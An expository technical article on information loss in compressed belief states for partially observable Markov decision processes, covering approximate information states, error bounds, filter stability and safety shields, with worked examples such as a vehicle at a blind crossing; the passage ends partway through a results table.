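# Information loss in compressed belief states and safe control under partial observability

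## Hidden states, beliefs and why agents compress them

Many agents have to act without seeing everything that affects the outcome. A robot in an office building can mistake a T-junction for a bend in the corridor, and a physician treats a disease that can only be inferred from symptoms and test results. Control theory and artificial intelligence describe such cases in terms of hidden states and beliefs. The hidden state is the true condition of the world, which the agent cannot observe directly. The belief is the probability distribution over hidden states given all the agent's past actions and observations.

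An agent that holds the exact belief needs no other record of its past to earn as much reward as possible. But an exact belief about a realistic world contains too many numbers to plan with, and often too many to store. Most working agents therefore keep something smaller, such as a best guess, a set of samples or a paragraph of text. Research from 1960s control theory to present-day work on language models examines how much this leaves out and whether the missing information would have changed the agent's behaviour.

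### The model and a blind crossing

The standard model is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. Åström (1965), in *Optimal Control of Markov Processes with Incomplete State Information I*, gave an early general treatment, and Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, carried the methods over from operations research into artificial intelligence. A POMDP consists of:

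- a set $S$ of hidden states, a set $A$ of actions and a set $\Omega$ of observations;
- transition probabilities $T(s,a,s')$, the chance that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$;
- observation probabilities $O(s',a,o)$, the chance of observation $o$ once action $a$ has led to $s'$;
- a reward $R(s,a)$ for taking action $a$ in state $s$;
- a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less.

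"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. The agent aims to maximise the expected discounted sum of rewards, $E\left[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\right]$. The model has no separate category for actions that gather information, since any action may both change the world and provide information. Kaelbling and colleagues give the example of a robot that learns it is in a dead end by crashing into the wall.

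A very small POMDP is enough to show most of what follows. A vehicle nears a blind crossing where a person may be standing. There are two hidden states, "clear" and "person", and two actions. Driving earns +10 if the crossing is clear and −1000 if it is not; waiting earns 0. If $p$ is the probability of a person, driving has an expected reward of

$$10(1-p) - 1000p = 10 - 1010p,$$

which beats waiting only when $p$ is below 10/1010, about 0.0099. The vehicle also has a detector. It reports a person with probability 0.7 if one is there and with probability 0.05 if nobody is. Suppose too that nobody steps on or off the crossing during the approach, so that the hidden state stays put, and that repeated readings err independently.

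### Updating the belief

After each action and observation, Bayes' rule turns the old belief $b$ into a new one:

$$b'(s') = \frac{O(s',a,o)\,\sum_{s} T(s,a,s')\,b(s)}{\Pr(o \mid a,b)}.$$

The sum applies the world's dynamics to the old belief. The factor in front of it weights each candidate state by the probability that the state would produce the observation. The denominator is the total of these products over all $s'$, so the new probabilities add up to 1.

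At the crossing, let the vehicle start from $p = 0.02$. Without the detector it should wait, since driving would cost 10.2 on average. A "nothing" reading changes the belief to

$$\frac{0.02 \times 0.3}{0.02 \times 0.3 + 0.98 \times 0.95} = \frac{0.006}{0.937} \approx 0.0064,$$

and the vehicle should drive. A "person" reading gives 0.014/0.063, about 0.22, and it should wait. A false alarm is still the likelier explanation of that second reading, by nearly four to one, but the payoffs are so lopsided that this hardly matters. The vehicle would then need three "nothing" readings in a row to bring $p$ back under the threshold.

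### Why the belief is enough

The belief is a sufficient statistic for expected discounted reward, meaning that once the agent knows its current belief, the rest of the history adds no information about that reward. The expected immediate reward of any action $a$ is $\sum_s b(s)R(s,a)$, which depends on the past only through $b$. The probability of each possible next observation $o$ is also a sum weighted by $b$. The update formula then computes the next belief from $b$, $a$ and $o$ alone, so the expected reward one step later also depends on the past only through $b$. The same argument applies to every later step.

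At the crossing, the belief discards the order of the readings. "Person" followed by "nothing" leaves $p$ at about 0.083, and so does "nothing" followed by "person". No policy could have earned more reward by remembering the order.

The belief state is sufficient only under certain conditions. Kaelbling and colleagues assume that the agent updates with correct transition and observation probabilities. With a wrong detector model, $p$ would generally not be the correct probability. Hauskrecht (2000), in *Value-Function Approximations for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, points out that a distribution over the present state is not sufficient when observations arrive late or actions take effect after a lag. Some objectives other than expected reward also require more information than this distribution contains.

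### Policies and values over beliefs

Because the belief suffices, a policy can be a rule that maps beliefs to actions. Its value at a belief is the expected discounted sum of rewards from there on. The best achievable value satisfies the Bellman equation,

$$V^*(b) = \max_{a}\Big[\sum_s b(s)R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{o} \Pr(o \mid a,b)\,V^*(b^{a,o})\Big],$$

where $b^{a,o}$ is the updated belief. The hidden-state problem has become a fully observable one, whose "states" are beliefs.

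Kaelbling and colleagues write a plan as a tree, in which each action leads to a branch for every possible observation, and each branch has its own next action. The value of a fixed tree is a weighted average of its values in the individual states, so it is a straight line over the beliefs (or a plane, with more than two states). For any finite number of steps, this value function is the highest of these lines at each belief, because the agent picks the best tree. It bends upwards towards the certain beliefs at the edges, where the agent can pick an action that suits the actual state.

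If the vehicle must decide immediately at the crossing, the value of each choice is linear in $p$: 0 for waiting and $10 - 1010p$ for driving. If it can first take one free detector reading, it has four plans: always wait, always drive, drive only on "nothing", and drive only on "person". The third plan has value $9.5 - 309.5p$, which is 3.31 at $p = 0.02$. Without the reading, the best value at that $p$ is 0, so the reading is worth 3.31. The fourth plan is never best. Always driving is best when $p$ is below about 0.0007, driving only on "nothing" is best from there to about 0.031, and always waiting is best above that.

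### Why exact planning breaks down

A belief over $|S|$ states takes $|S| - 1$ numbers, so a belief over two states is a single number. Twenty spots around a junction, each either occupied or empty, already give over a million states. In *Finding Approximate POMDP Solutions Through Belief Compression*, Roy, Gordon and Thrun (2005) worked with a robot called Pearl in a Pittsburgh retirement home. Its map covered 53.6 by 37.9 metres, which is about 203,000 ten-centimetre squares including the walls, while the exact planners of the time could handle a few hundred states.

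Planning with such beliefs is harder than storing them, because a plan has to assign an action to every belief the agent might reach, and the number of candidate plans grows very quickly with each step. Hauskrecht calculates that a value function made of $n$ lines can grow to $|A|\,n^{|\Omega|}$ lines after one more step. With two actions and two observations, the count rises from 2 lines for one step to 8, 128, 32,768 and then more than two billion for five steps. A planner can discard most of these lines because at every belief some other line is higher, but finding which lines to keep is intractable in the worst case.

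*Quasipolynomial-Time Planning for Decodable POMDPs* (2026) describes two obstacles to planning when an agent can't see the state. An agent that plans from its raw history has to account for exponentially more possible histories as the horizon grows, which is the "curse of history". An agent that plans from its belief avoids this but has to plan over a continuous space with nearly as many dimensions as the world has states, which is the "curse of dimensionality". If the agent could see the state, planning would take on the order of $K^4$ operations for a problem with at most $K$ states, $K$ actions and $K$ time steps.

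The difficulty is inherent in the problem. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1987) proved in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* that the partially observed problem is PSPACE-complete. This places it among the hardest problems solvable with polynomial memory, and most computer scientists suspect that no polynomial-time algorithm can solve it. They also showed that even after unlimited computation in advance, an agent most likely could not carry out an optimal policy with polynomial time and memory while it runs. Over an infinite discounted horizon, the exact problem is undecidable, so no algorithm can settle it in every case, although a long enough finite horizon approximates the optimal value as closely as desired.

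Those results are still central to the field. *On the Complexity Gap Between POMDPs and Multi-Environment POMDPs* (2026) repeats both and describes a continuing search for easier special classes of POMDP. *Multi-Environment POMDPs with Finite-Horizon Objectives* (2026) studies a variant in which the agent also does not know which of several models is correct. Its faster exact algorithm outperformed earlier tools, and the longest horizon it solved was seven steps.

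Worst cases need not be typical, however. Roy and colleagues observed that a navigating robot's beliefs tend to look similar, with probability concentrated in one or two clusters that move and spread or shrink. A belief scattered at random over the whole building is possible in theory but almost never occurs. If the beliefs that do occur lie close to a small region of the space of possible beliefs, an agent may only need to represent that region.

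### Compression, lossless and lossy

A compression is a map $f$ from beliefs to smaller summaries, $z = f(b)$. Poupart and Boutilier (2002), in *Value-directed Compression of POMDPs*, call a compression lossless if the agent can still evaluate every policy exactly from $z$, and lossy otherwise. On a small coffee-fetching test problem with 32 states, they found a lossless summary with seven dimensions. They did not expect such small lossless summaries to exist in general, and later work on approximate information states measures how far a summary is from being lossless.

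"Every policy" is a demanding standard. Suppose the vehicle at the crossing stores a single bit, whether $p$ is below 0.0099. If it must decide at once, the bit is all it needs to choose correctly. But the bit does not determine the value of driving, which is 3.5 at $p = 0.0064$ and 7.9 at $p = 0.0020$, the belief after two "nothing" readings. The bit is also not enough for the vehicle to update correctly after another reading. It is the same for beliefs of 0.0064 and 0.0005, but a "person" report raises the first to 0.083, where the vehicle should wait, and the second only to about 0.007, where it should drive.

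A lossy summary can still be enough to follow one particular policy, even the best one. Kaelbling and colleagues show this with the tiger problem, which closely resembles the crossing. An agent faces two doors, one with a tiger behind it (−100) and one with a reward (+10), and can listen for the tiger (−1) with 85% accuracy. Starting from even odds, the optimal policy is to listen until the tiger has been heard two more times on one side than on the other, then open the door where it was heard less often. The agent can do this by moving between a few memory states, without storing probabilities. The number of states it needs is hard to predict from the problem. When listening accuracy drops to 65%, the required lead rises from two to five, and the paper reports no known bound on the controller's size in terms of the problem's size.

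### Measuring the difference between two beliefs

One can judge a lossy summary by reconstructing a belief $q$ from it and comparing $q$ with the true belief $b$. For example, the vehicle has $p = 0.0064$ after a "nothing" reading. If the summary records only the most likely state, the reconstructed belief assigns probability 1 to "clear".

The support of a belief is the set of states to which it gives non-zero probability. Here the true belief has two states in its support and the reconstruction has one. Bayes' rule multiplies the old probability of each state, so an agent that updates from the reconstruction will keep $p$ at zero however many "person" readings it gets, unless its model includes a chance that somebody walks onto the crossing.

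Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same event,

$$\mathrm{TV}(b,q) = \tfrac12 \sum_s |b(s) - q(s)|.$$

With two states this is just the gap between the two values of $p$, here 0.0064.

KL divergence, short for Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how badly $q$ stands in for $b$:

$$\mathrm{KL}(b\,\|\,q) = \sum_s b(s)\,\ln\frac{b(s)}{q(s)}.$$

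At the crossing, $\mathrm{KL}(b\,\|\,q)$ is infinite because $q$ assigns zero probability to a state that has positive probability under $b$. The measure is asymmetric, and $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,b)$ is only about 0.0064.

None of these numbers depends on rewards. In *Value-Directed Belief State Approximation for POMDPs*, Poupart and Boutilier (2000) therefore argued that an agent that has to act should not necessarily aim to keep the KL divergence small. At the crossing, beliefs of 0.0064 and 0.0104 are 0.004 apart in total variation and call for opposite actions, while the vehicle waits at both 0.22 and 0.62, which are a hundred times further apart.

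### What agents keep instead

The summaries in use differ a good deal in what they throw away.

- A single state, usually the mean or the mode of the belief. Roy and colleagues show a planner of this kind drifting off its path and wrongly concluding that it has reached the goal.
- A few numbers, such as the centre and spread that a Kalman filter maintains. These suit one compact cloud of uncertainty, and fit badly when a robot is in the north-east corner of either the fourth floor or the seventh.
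- A separate probability for each variable, without the correlations between them. *Factorization Regret mediates compositional generalization in latent space* (2026) suggests that memory, in animals too, could hold statistics of this sort.
- A coarse grid, in which neighbouring states or beliefs share a cell.
- A window of the last $L$ observations and actions. *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) defines an approximate belief that starts from a fixed prior $L$ steps back and updates from there.
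- The current node of a finite-state controller, as in the tiger problem. *Recursive Filtering and Stochastic Control under Finite Partition-Based Observations* (2026) notes that such controllers cut complexity at the price of an information loss whose effect on performance someone has to quantify.
- A set of particles, or sampled states. *Safety-critical Control Under Partial Observability* (2026) describes them as the means by which recent online planners handle continuous worlds, and *Scalable Rao-Blackwellized Online Planning for High-Dimensional POMDPs* (2026) adds that consistent planning over long horizons takes many more of them.
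- The internal vector of a recurrent neural network, which training shapes and which need not correspond to any explicit probability.
- A text that a language model writes about its own history. In *Meta-Cognitive Memory Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), the resulting belief is a mixture over all the histories that could have led to the same text.

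## When a compressed belief loses nothing, and how errors spread

A summary can be far smaller than the belief and still keep everything needed to maximize expected reward. The belief is sufficient because it determines the expected reward of every action and the probabilities of every possible next belief. A smaller summary is also sufficient if it determines those expected rewards and the probabilities of its own next value. In *Approximate Information State for Approximate Planning and Reinforcement Learning*, Subramanian, Sinha and colleagues (2022) used these two properties to define a sufficient summary and worked out how much expected reward an agent can lose when its summary has them only approximately.

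### Two conditions for a lossless summary

Let $h$ be everything the agent has done and observed, and $z$ the summary it computes from $h$. The summary is an information state if, for every history and every action $a$,

- it predicts the next reward: $E[r \mid h,a] = E[r \mid z,a]$;
- it predicts its own next value: $\Pr(z' \mid h,a) = \Pr(z' \mid z,a)$.

The two conditions guarantee that the current summary $z$ is enough to predict the expected reward and the next summary $z'$. We can therefore value a plan by moving from one summary to the next and adding up the expected rewards. This calculation never returns to the full beliefs $b, b', b''$, so $z$ does not need to predict the next belief or hold enough information to reconstruct the current one.

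Suppose the camera at the blind crossing also records an advertising screen, which cycles through its pictures regardless of who is standing there. The full belief covers both the person and the screen. The vehicle's probability $p$ that a person is there meets both conditions by itself, although it doesn't help predict the next picture. Subramanian and colleagues describe the general case, in which the state has two parts that evolve independently and the reward depends on only one of them.

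An agent that does not keep its history also needs a rule for computing $z'$ from $z$, the action and the new observation. If a summary has such a rule and predicts the next observation, it also predicts its own next value. These two conditions are often easier to check, but requiring both is stricter than necessary, and $p$ would fail that test because of the screen.

When both conditions hold, the agent can plan with the summary in place of the belief,

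$$V(z) = \max_a E\big[r + \gamma V(z') \mid z, a\big],$$

and a policy that solves this equation earns as much as any policy that remembers the whole history. Subramanian and colleagues collect cases where $z$ is very small. A machine wears out unseen until somebody inspects it: the condition at the last inspection and the time since then are enough to decide when to inspect again. If the dynamics are linear, the noise is Gaussian and the cost is quadratic, the mean of the belief is enough. Where observations arrive late, which Hauskrecht gave as a case in which the belief about the present state falls short, a belief about the delayed state together with the most recent actions will do.

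All of these depend on the reward as well as on the world. If the screen at the crossing were a warning sign, and ignoring it broke a rule without reducing the reward, $p$ would still pass both tests.

### Approximate information states

Most summaries fail these tests by some margin. An agent that plans with such a summary has its own estimate of the reward, $\hat r(z,a)$, and its own model of the next summary, $\hat P(z' \mid z,a)$. Subramanian and colleagues call the summary an approximate information state with errors $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ if, for every history and action,

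$$\big|E[r\mid h,a]-\hat r(z,a)\big|\le\varepsilon \quad\text{and}\quad d\big(\Pr(z'\mid h,a),\,\hat P(z'\mid z,a)\big)\le\delta,$$

where $d$ is a distance between distributions. The agent solves the planning equation with $\hat r$ and $\hat P$, obtains a value function $\hat V$, and follows the policy $\hat\pi$ that looks best under it. Then, for every history,

$$\big|V^*(h)-\hat V(z)\big|\le\alpha \quad\text{and}\quad V^*(h)-V^{\hat\pi}(h)\le 2\alpha, \quad\text{with}\quad \alpha=\frac{\varepsilon+\gamma\rho\,\delta}{1-\gamma}.$$

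Here $V^*(h)$ is the best value achievable with full memory, and $\rho$ is the most the average of $\hat V$ can change per unit of distance between two distributions. For total variation distance as defined earlier, $\rho$ is the span of $\hat V$, its highest value minus its lowest. Subramanian and colleagues omit the factor of one half from their definition of total variation, so their $\delta$ is twice as large and their $\rho$ is half as large, which leaves the product unchanged.

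The proof compares one step of planning from the full history with one step of planning from the summary. The two can differ in three ways. The estimated reward may be off, by at most $\varepsilon$. The values one step later may differ, by at most $\alpha$, which the discount reduces to $\gamma\alpha$. And the agent averages $\hat V$ over slightly wrong probabilities for the next summary, which contributes at most $\gamma\rho\delta$. The total error therefore satisfies $\alpha = \varepsilon+\gamma\rho\delta+\gamma\alpha$, and solving for $\alpha$ gives the formula. (The published proof does this for a finite number of steps, working backwards from the last, and then lets the number grow.)

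The policy bound is double the value bound because the policy's true value and the best achievable value can each differ from $\hat V$ by up to $\alpha$, in opposite directions. The same three-part comparison gives the $\alpha$ bound for the policy's true value.

### What a one per cent error can cost

Take rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount factor of 0.95. Total discounted reward then lies between 0 and 20, so the span of $\hat V$ is at most 20. Let the reward estimates be perfect, $\varepsilon=0$, and let the predicted probabilities for the next summary be off by at most $\delta = 0.01$ for any event. Then

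$$\alpha=\frac{0.95\times 20\times 0.01}{0.05}=3.8,$$

and the policy may lose up to $2\alpha = 7.6$ out of a possible 20. (If 0.01 is the distance in the paper's own convention, the figure is 3.8.)

A one per cent error grows this much because the bound depends on the horizon twice. A mistake about the next summary can make the agent misjudge the value of everything that follows, which can be as high as 20, and the agent can make such a mistake at each of the roughly 20 steps that matter. At a discount factor of 0.99, the same $\delta$ gives a bound of 198, which is uninformative because the total cannot exceed 100.

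The guarantee is weaker when it is calculated from errors in the belief itself. Subramanian and colleagues consider an agent that can reconstruct every belief with a total absolute error, summed over all states, of at most 0.01. With the rewards and discount above, their formula gives a possible loss of 23.2, again more than the whole range. The earlier result they improve on gives 160.

So a bound of this kind can seldom certify a particular agent. It is more useful for setting a design target. To guarantee a loss below 0.2, one per cent of the range, $\delta$ would have to be about 0.00026. When the horizon is long, prediction errors also deserve more attention than reward errors, because the bound multiplies them by the extra factor $\rho$. A large bound is not evidence that the actual loss is large. Subramanian and colleagues point out that $\rho\delta$ can be replaced by the actual error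 in the expected next value, which may be far smaller if the summaries the agent confuses have similar values.

The experiments compared a learning method built on the two conditions with a standard recurrent agent in 16 simulated environments. In the new method, a recurrent network produced the summary, and training penalised its errors in predicting rewards and observations. On three small problems, including the tiger problem, both methods came close to the solutions of a conventional planner. On two medium-sized problems, the new method again came close. The standard agent matched it on one, a drone task, but got stuck on the other, in which a rover samples rocks. The other 11 environments were grid worlds too large for the planner, with five training runs each. The new method reached higher returns on most of them, and the standard agent learned nothing on four. But the new method learned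 nothing on the two grids with lava, where one wrong step ends the episode.

These results mainly support using the conditions as training targets and do less to test the bound. The theorem needs $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ to hold for every history, but training minimised squared errors averaged over the episodes the agent experienced. A history that almost never occurs can have a very large error and barely change that average. *Scalable Policy-Based RL Algorithms for POMDPs* (Anjarlekar, Etesami and Srikant, 2025) also describes this training objective as misaligned with the guarantee.

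### When tracking errors fade and when they grow

An agent that compresses its belief at every step also updates from the compressed version, so each new error adds to the earlier ones. In *Tractable Inference for Complex Stochastic Processes*, Boyen and Koller (1998) analysed a monitoring system that keeps a compact approximation of the belief. They showed that the error contracts exponentially as the process evolves, so the total error stays bounded indefinitely even with a new approximation at every step.

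The contraction comes from randomness in the world. Suppose that at each step a person walks onto an empty crossing with probability 0.01, and a person already there leaves with probability 0.19. One step turns the probability $p$ that the crossing is occupied into $0.01+0.8p$. If two vehicles have different values of $p$, each step multiplies the difference by 0.8, so about a tenth of it is left after ten steps without readings. If each compression adds an error of at most $e$, the total error cannot exceed $e(1+0.8+0.64+\dots)=5e$.

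In the original example nobody stepped on or off, so the dynamics did not reduce errors. Enough readings would still bring two vehicles into agreement, provided neither had set $p$ to exactly 0 or 1, but a vehicle may have to act before then.

Observations are harder to analyse than dynamics because a single observation can magnify an error. Kutay, Eryilmaz and Shroff (2026), in *Finite-Memory Control of POMDPs*, treat the two steps of the belief update separately. Moving two beliefs through the same dynamics under the same action never increases the total variation distance between them. Applying Bayes' rule can increase it, and the increase may be severe when the observation was unlikely.

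KL divergence has a better guarantee, but it holds only on average. If the readings follow their true probabilities, the expected KL divergence from the true belief to the approximation cannot rise when a reading comes in. For the two beliefs that the one-bit summary confused, with $p=0.0064$ as the true belief and 0.0005 as the approximation, the divergence is 0.0104.

| Reading | Probability | True $p$ afterwards | Approximate $p$ afterwards | KL divergence afterwards |
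|---|---|---|---|---|
| "nothing" | 0.946 | 0.0020 | 0.0002 | 0.0033 |
| "person" | 0.054 | 0.083 | 0.007 | 0.132 |

The average divergence after the reading is 0.0103, slightly lower than before. But if the detector reports a person, the divergence becomes nearly thirteen times as large, and in that case the two beliefs lead to opposite actions. A guarantee about average tracking error can therefore hold even if the errors just after an alarm are large.

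Later work often assumes filter stability. A filter is the procedure that updates the belief, and it is stable if two agents with different initial beliefs come to agree after taking the same actions and seeing the same observations. Anjarlekar and colleagues assume a uniform version, in which every update multiplies the total variation distance between two beliefs by at most $1-\rho_f$, whatever the action and observation, for some fixed $\rho_f$ between 0 and 1. Any two histories with the same last $l$ steps therefore lead to beliefs at most $(1-\rho_f)^l$ apart, which is the argument for letting an agent remember only a short window.

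The uniform assumption holds most readily when the state moves around a lot and observations are informative but noisy. It excludes some ordinary sensors. In the earlier example of people stepping on and off the crossing, suppose one vehicle has $p=0$ and another has $p=0.01$. The dynamics move these values to 0.010 and 0.018, and a "person" reading then raises them to 0.124 and 0.204. The gap has grown eightfold in one update, so the crossing violates the assumption even though its dynamics mix well. Anjarlekar and colleagues suggest that a weaker condition, with contraction over every $k$ steps, might be enough, but leave this to future work.

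### Bounds from 2025 and 2026

Under their stability assumption, Anjarlekar and colleagues obtain a tighter bound on the value error. Write $x=(1-\rho_f)^l$ for the remaining disagreement between beliefs and let rewards have size at most 1. Planning with the last $l$ steps then misjudges the optimal value by at most

$$\frac{2x}{1-\gamma}+\frac{2\gamma x}{(1-\gamma)(1-\gamma+\gamma x)}.$$

The improvement comes from the term $\gamma x$ in the last denominator. At $\gamma=0.95$ and $x=0.01$, the bound is 6.8 with this term and 8.0 without it. At $x=0.001$, the two figures are 0.79 and 0.80. The improvement is largest where the bound is too loose to be of much use, and as the errors shrink, the bound's scaling approaches the usual $1/(1-\gamma)^2$. Unlike some earlier results, the bound holds for each history, not only on average over histories.

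*Smaller Abstract State Spaces Enable Cross-Scale Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) relaxes a different assumption, that the agent has learned what to do after every history. Its bound covers worlds with infinitely many states. When the compression error is small, the possible loss depends mainly on how often the agent meets histories it did not see in training.

Kutay and colleagues ask the opposite question, how much an agent must lose if its memory holds only $B$ bits. They look for groups of beliefs that call for different actions, where any wrong action causes at least a fixed loss. The agent's unavoidable loss is at least this fixed loss, discounted for time and multiplied by both the probability of reaching such a belief and a measure of how much the memory and the current observation leave unresolved.

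In one example they calculate the loss exactly. An agent tracks an object moving around a ring of $K$ positions and earns 1 for each correct guess. With probability $q$ a beacon reveals the position, and otherwise the agent learns only how far the object has just moved. If the number of memory states, $2^B$, divides $K$, the smallest possible loss is

$$\frac{\gamma(1-q)}{1-\gamma}\Big(1-\frac{2^B}{K}\Big).$$

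With 16 positions, $q=0.5$ and $\gamma=0.95$, an agent with four bits of memory loses nothing, since it can store the last position and add the movement. With three bits, it loses at least 4.75 out of 20, however it uses them.

The same paper proposes RECAP, a method that stores one of a fixed list of representative beliefs and chooses the list partly by how much reward the resulting actions would lose. Among methods with equal memory, RECAP came first or tied for first on nine of 11 standard test problems and second on the other two. On the 4x4 problem, with 16 memory states, its average return was 3.71, against 3.73 for a planner with the full belief. A list chosen only to minimise the average total variation distance returned 0.54. This result agrees with Poupart and Boutilier's older argument that closeness to the true belief is the wrong target for an agent that has to act. Sixteen memory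 states were too few on the larger 4x5x2 problem, where RECAP returned 0.60 and the full-belief planner 2.08.

The paper's upper bound on RECAP's loss provides little support for these results. To keep unlikely observations from magnifying errors, the method mixes a little of a fixed, spread-out distribution into the stored belief before each update, with a weight of 0.02 in the experiments. At that weight, the constant that limits the magnification is at least 98, and the theorem requires its product with the discount factor to be below 1. The discount factor would therefore have to be below about 0.01, which would give almost no weight to anything beyond the present step. A separate bound covers updates without mixing, under a further local condition.

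### Expected reward and worst cases

All of these value bounds limit the expected loss in discounted reward, but not how that loss is spread across possible outcomes. In the earlier example, with rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount factor of 0.95, a crash that ends all future reward reduces discounted reward by at most 20. Even the demanding guarantee of an expected loss below 0.2 therefore permits almost one extra immediate crash in every hundred runs, if the agent does as well as possible in the rest. If the reward function does not register crashes, the guarantee places no limit on them.

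*Approximate Information States for Worst-Case Control and Learning in Uncertain Systems* (2023) develops a worst-case counterpart that replaces probabilities with the sets of outcomes that remain possible. In *Worst-Case Control and Learning Using Partial Observations Over an Infinite Time-Horizon* (2023), a summary qualifies if the set of possible costs and next summaries that it implies is close to the set implied by the full history. Closeness is measured by Hausdorff distance, the furthest that any point of either set lies from the other set. A summary therefore cannot omit a high-cost outcome just because it is improbable. The theory again bounds the loss, this time in worst-case cost, but the first paper calls its reinforcement-learning example a toy problem and leaves realistic systems to later work.

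## What a safety requirement needs the summary to keep

The two conditions for a lossless summary refer only to reward. If the designer counts harm separately, as a safety cost, a summary can meet both conditions and still discard everything the agent needs to avoid harm. How much the agent has to keep depends on the safety requirement, and can be less or more than the full belief.

### A summary that is lossless for reward and blind to harm

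A delivery robot that always knows its own position comes to the door of a room that may be occupied. Going through the room earns a reward of 10, and going around it earns 8. Entering while somebody is inside incurs a safety cost of 1 but doesn't change the reward. The robot arrives with an occupancy probability $q$ of 0.001 on nine trips out of ten, and with $q = 0.3$ on the tenth.

A summary that keeps only the position is lossless for reward, because the position determines the reward of each action and the next position. But the summary is the same on all ten trips, so the robot has to treat them alike. A robot that maximises reward always enters, and it meets somebody on

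$$0.9\times 0.001+0.1\times 0.3=0.0309$$

of its trips, about 3%.

Suppose the operator wants this figure below 0.01. A robot that stores only its position does best by entering at random on 32% of trips, which earns an average reward of 8.65. A robot that also stores $q$ can enter when $q$ is 0.001 and go around when it is 0.3. It then earns 9.8 on average and meets somebody on 0.09% of trips.

The repair is to add safety cost to the things the summary must predict:

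$$E[c \mid h,a]=E[c \mid z,a].$$

The expected safety cost of entering is $q$. A summary that merges $q = 0.001$ and $q = 0.3$ fails this test, since any single prediction is wrong by at least 0.1495 in one of the two cases. Adding $q$ to the summary fixes this, but the summary must still be enough to predict its own next value, which now includes the next $q$. The robot's position and $q$ are enough if people come and go at constant known rates, but the summary must also include the time if occupancy follows a meeting timetable.

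This repair is right for a limit on expected safety cost. Other requirements call for different summaries.

| Requirement | A summary that suffices | A summary that can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Never reach a harmful state | The support | The most likely state |
| Keep the probability of harm below a limit | A belief over the hidden state and whether harm has already happened, plus the risk still allowed | The belief over the present state |
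| Keep expected safety cost within a budget | The belief, plus a price per unit of cost | Any summary that predicts only reward |
| Limit the tail of the total cost | A joint distribution over the hidden state and the cost so far | The belief over the present state |

### Never reaching a harmful state

When harm must have probability zero, it makes no difference whether a dangerous possibility has probability 0.3 or 0.001. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Junges and colleagues, 2022) builds on a theorem about this. In the paper, a belief is winning if some policy starting from it never reaches a harmful state and, where the task has a goal, reaches the goal with probability one. By the theorem, if a belief is winning, so is every other belief with the same support.

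At the door, the beliefs $q=0.001$ and $q=0.3$ both have the support {empty, occupied}, so the robot must stay out in both cases and merging them loses nothing under this requirement. The position-only summary fails because it also merges them with $q=0$, where entering is safe. Keeping only the most likely state is worse, because the robot would treat a room with $q=0.3$ as certainly empty.

A shield that uses the support works as follows.

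1. **Update the support.** After action $a$ and observation $o$, the support $B$ becomes
$$B'=\{s' : T(s,a,s')>0 \text{ for some } s\in B, \text{ and } O(s',a,o)>0\}.$$
This is the belief update with the probabilities left out.
2. **Compute the winning set in advance.** For pure avoidance, start with every support that contains no harmful state. Remove any support from which every action could lead to a support outside the set, and repeat until no more drop out. Where there is also a goal, the calculation must exclude dead ends too. Carr and colleagues use a satisfiability solver for this step.
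3. **Block actions.** At each step, allow an action only if every observation that could follow it leads to a winning support.

Suppose the robot can look through a glass door and see for certain whether the room is empty, and nobody comes or goes in the meantime. When the support is {empty, occupied}, the shield blocks entering and allows looking. After looking, the robot may enter if the support is {empty}, but has to go around if it is {occupied}.

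A shield cannot make the agent reach its goal. An agent that keeps trying every allowed action will eventually reach it, but the theory sets no limit on how long that takes.

### Experiments with shields

Carr and colleagues tested shields in six small grid worlds, with tasks such as crossing a maze of hidden traps or escaping a faster robot. They trained agents with five reinforcement learning methods. Their main results are for REINFORCE, a standard method that adjusts a policy directly from the returns of whole episodes. Each agent trained for 5,000 episodes, with at most one violation per episode. The counts below are averages over the six worlds.

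| Training | Violations during learning | Violations after learning |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Shield throughout | 0 | 0 |
| Shield removed suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
| Shield removed gradually | 27 | 5 |

The zeros follow from the theorem, provided the model is right, so the results on learning are more informative. Shielded agents usually learned faster, partly because their episodes no longer ended in early crashes. In the maze, an unshielded agent acting at random lasted about 12 steps before it hit a trap, while a shielded one reached the exit after about 47. Agents that received the support as an extra input, without a shield, also learned faster but still broke the rule.

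The benefit was small in the escape task. A random policy reached the door about 1% of the time without a shield and 8% with one. The shield often blocked nothing, and the collisions it prevented were so improbable that they barely affected the unshielded agent's average reward, so reward alone gave the agent little incentive to learn the safety rule.

### Objections to shields

A shield's guarantee holds only if its model includes every transition that can occur. The model needs no probabilities, which makes it easier to obtain than a full POMDP. For pure avoidance, it may also include transitions that never occur, but a goal requirement needs the exact set of possible transitions.

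One reply is to learn the model from observed behaviour. In *Automata Learning meets Shielding*, Tappler and colleagues (2022) build shields from learned probabilistic models of the environment, and describe related work that recomputes a shield at regular intervals as new data arrive. Learning helps when nobody can specify the model in advance. But data cannot show that an event that hasn't occurred yet is impossible, so a learned model gives weaker assurance than a correct one.

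A shield can also block nearly everything, and including every conceivable transition makes this problem worse. If the robot relies on the detector from the blind crossing, which misses a person 30% of the time, instead of the glass door, no reading can remove "occupied" from the support. The robot is therefore never allowed to enter, even after a hundred "nothing" readings. The same happens if the model allows for somebody walking in after the robot looks and before it enters.

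Some tasks contain actions that shrink the support. In the escape task, the agent could scan the whole grid, and in one run it did so after the shield blocked moves south and east. Another option is to use the shield only early in training and then phase it out. This gives up the guarantee, but it left few violations in the experiments. Carr and colleagues suggest phasing out the shield when entering a forbidden state is unfortunate but not critical.

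The number of supports is also a difficulty, because a world with $n$ states has $2^n-1$ of them and computing a winning policy takes exponential time in the worst case. But a solver in a later study took only one second to find a shield for the smallest maze, which had 37 states and therefore about 137 billion conceivable supports.

*Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability* (Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu, 2025) splits a large world into parts, such as the four quadrants of a grid. Each part also includes the states just across its border, so that its shield can check moves out of the part. The agent tracks a separate support for each part and may take an action only if all the shields allow it. The paper proves that the combined shield keeps the agent out of every forbidden state, provided the parts together cover the whole world and its possible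 starting states.

The study used four of the earlier tasks at several sizes, with a time limit of 100,000 seconds.

| Task | States in the full model | Single shield | Shield in parts |
|---|---|---|---|
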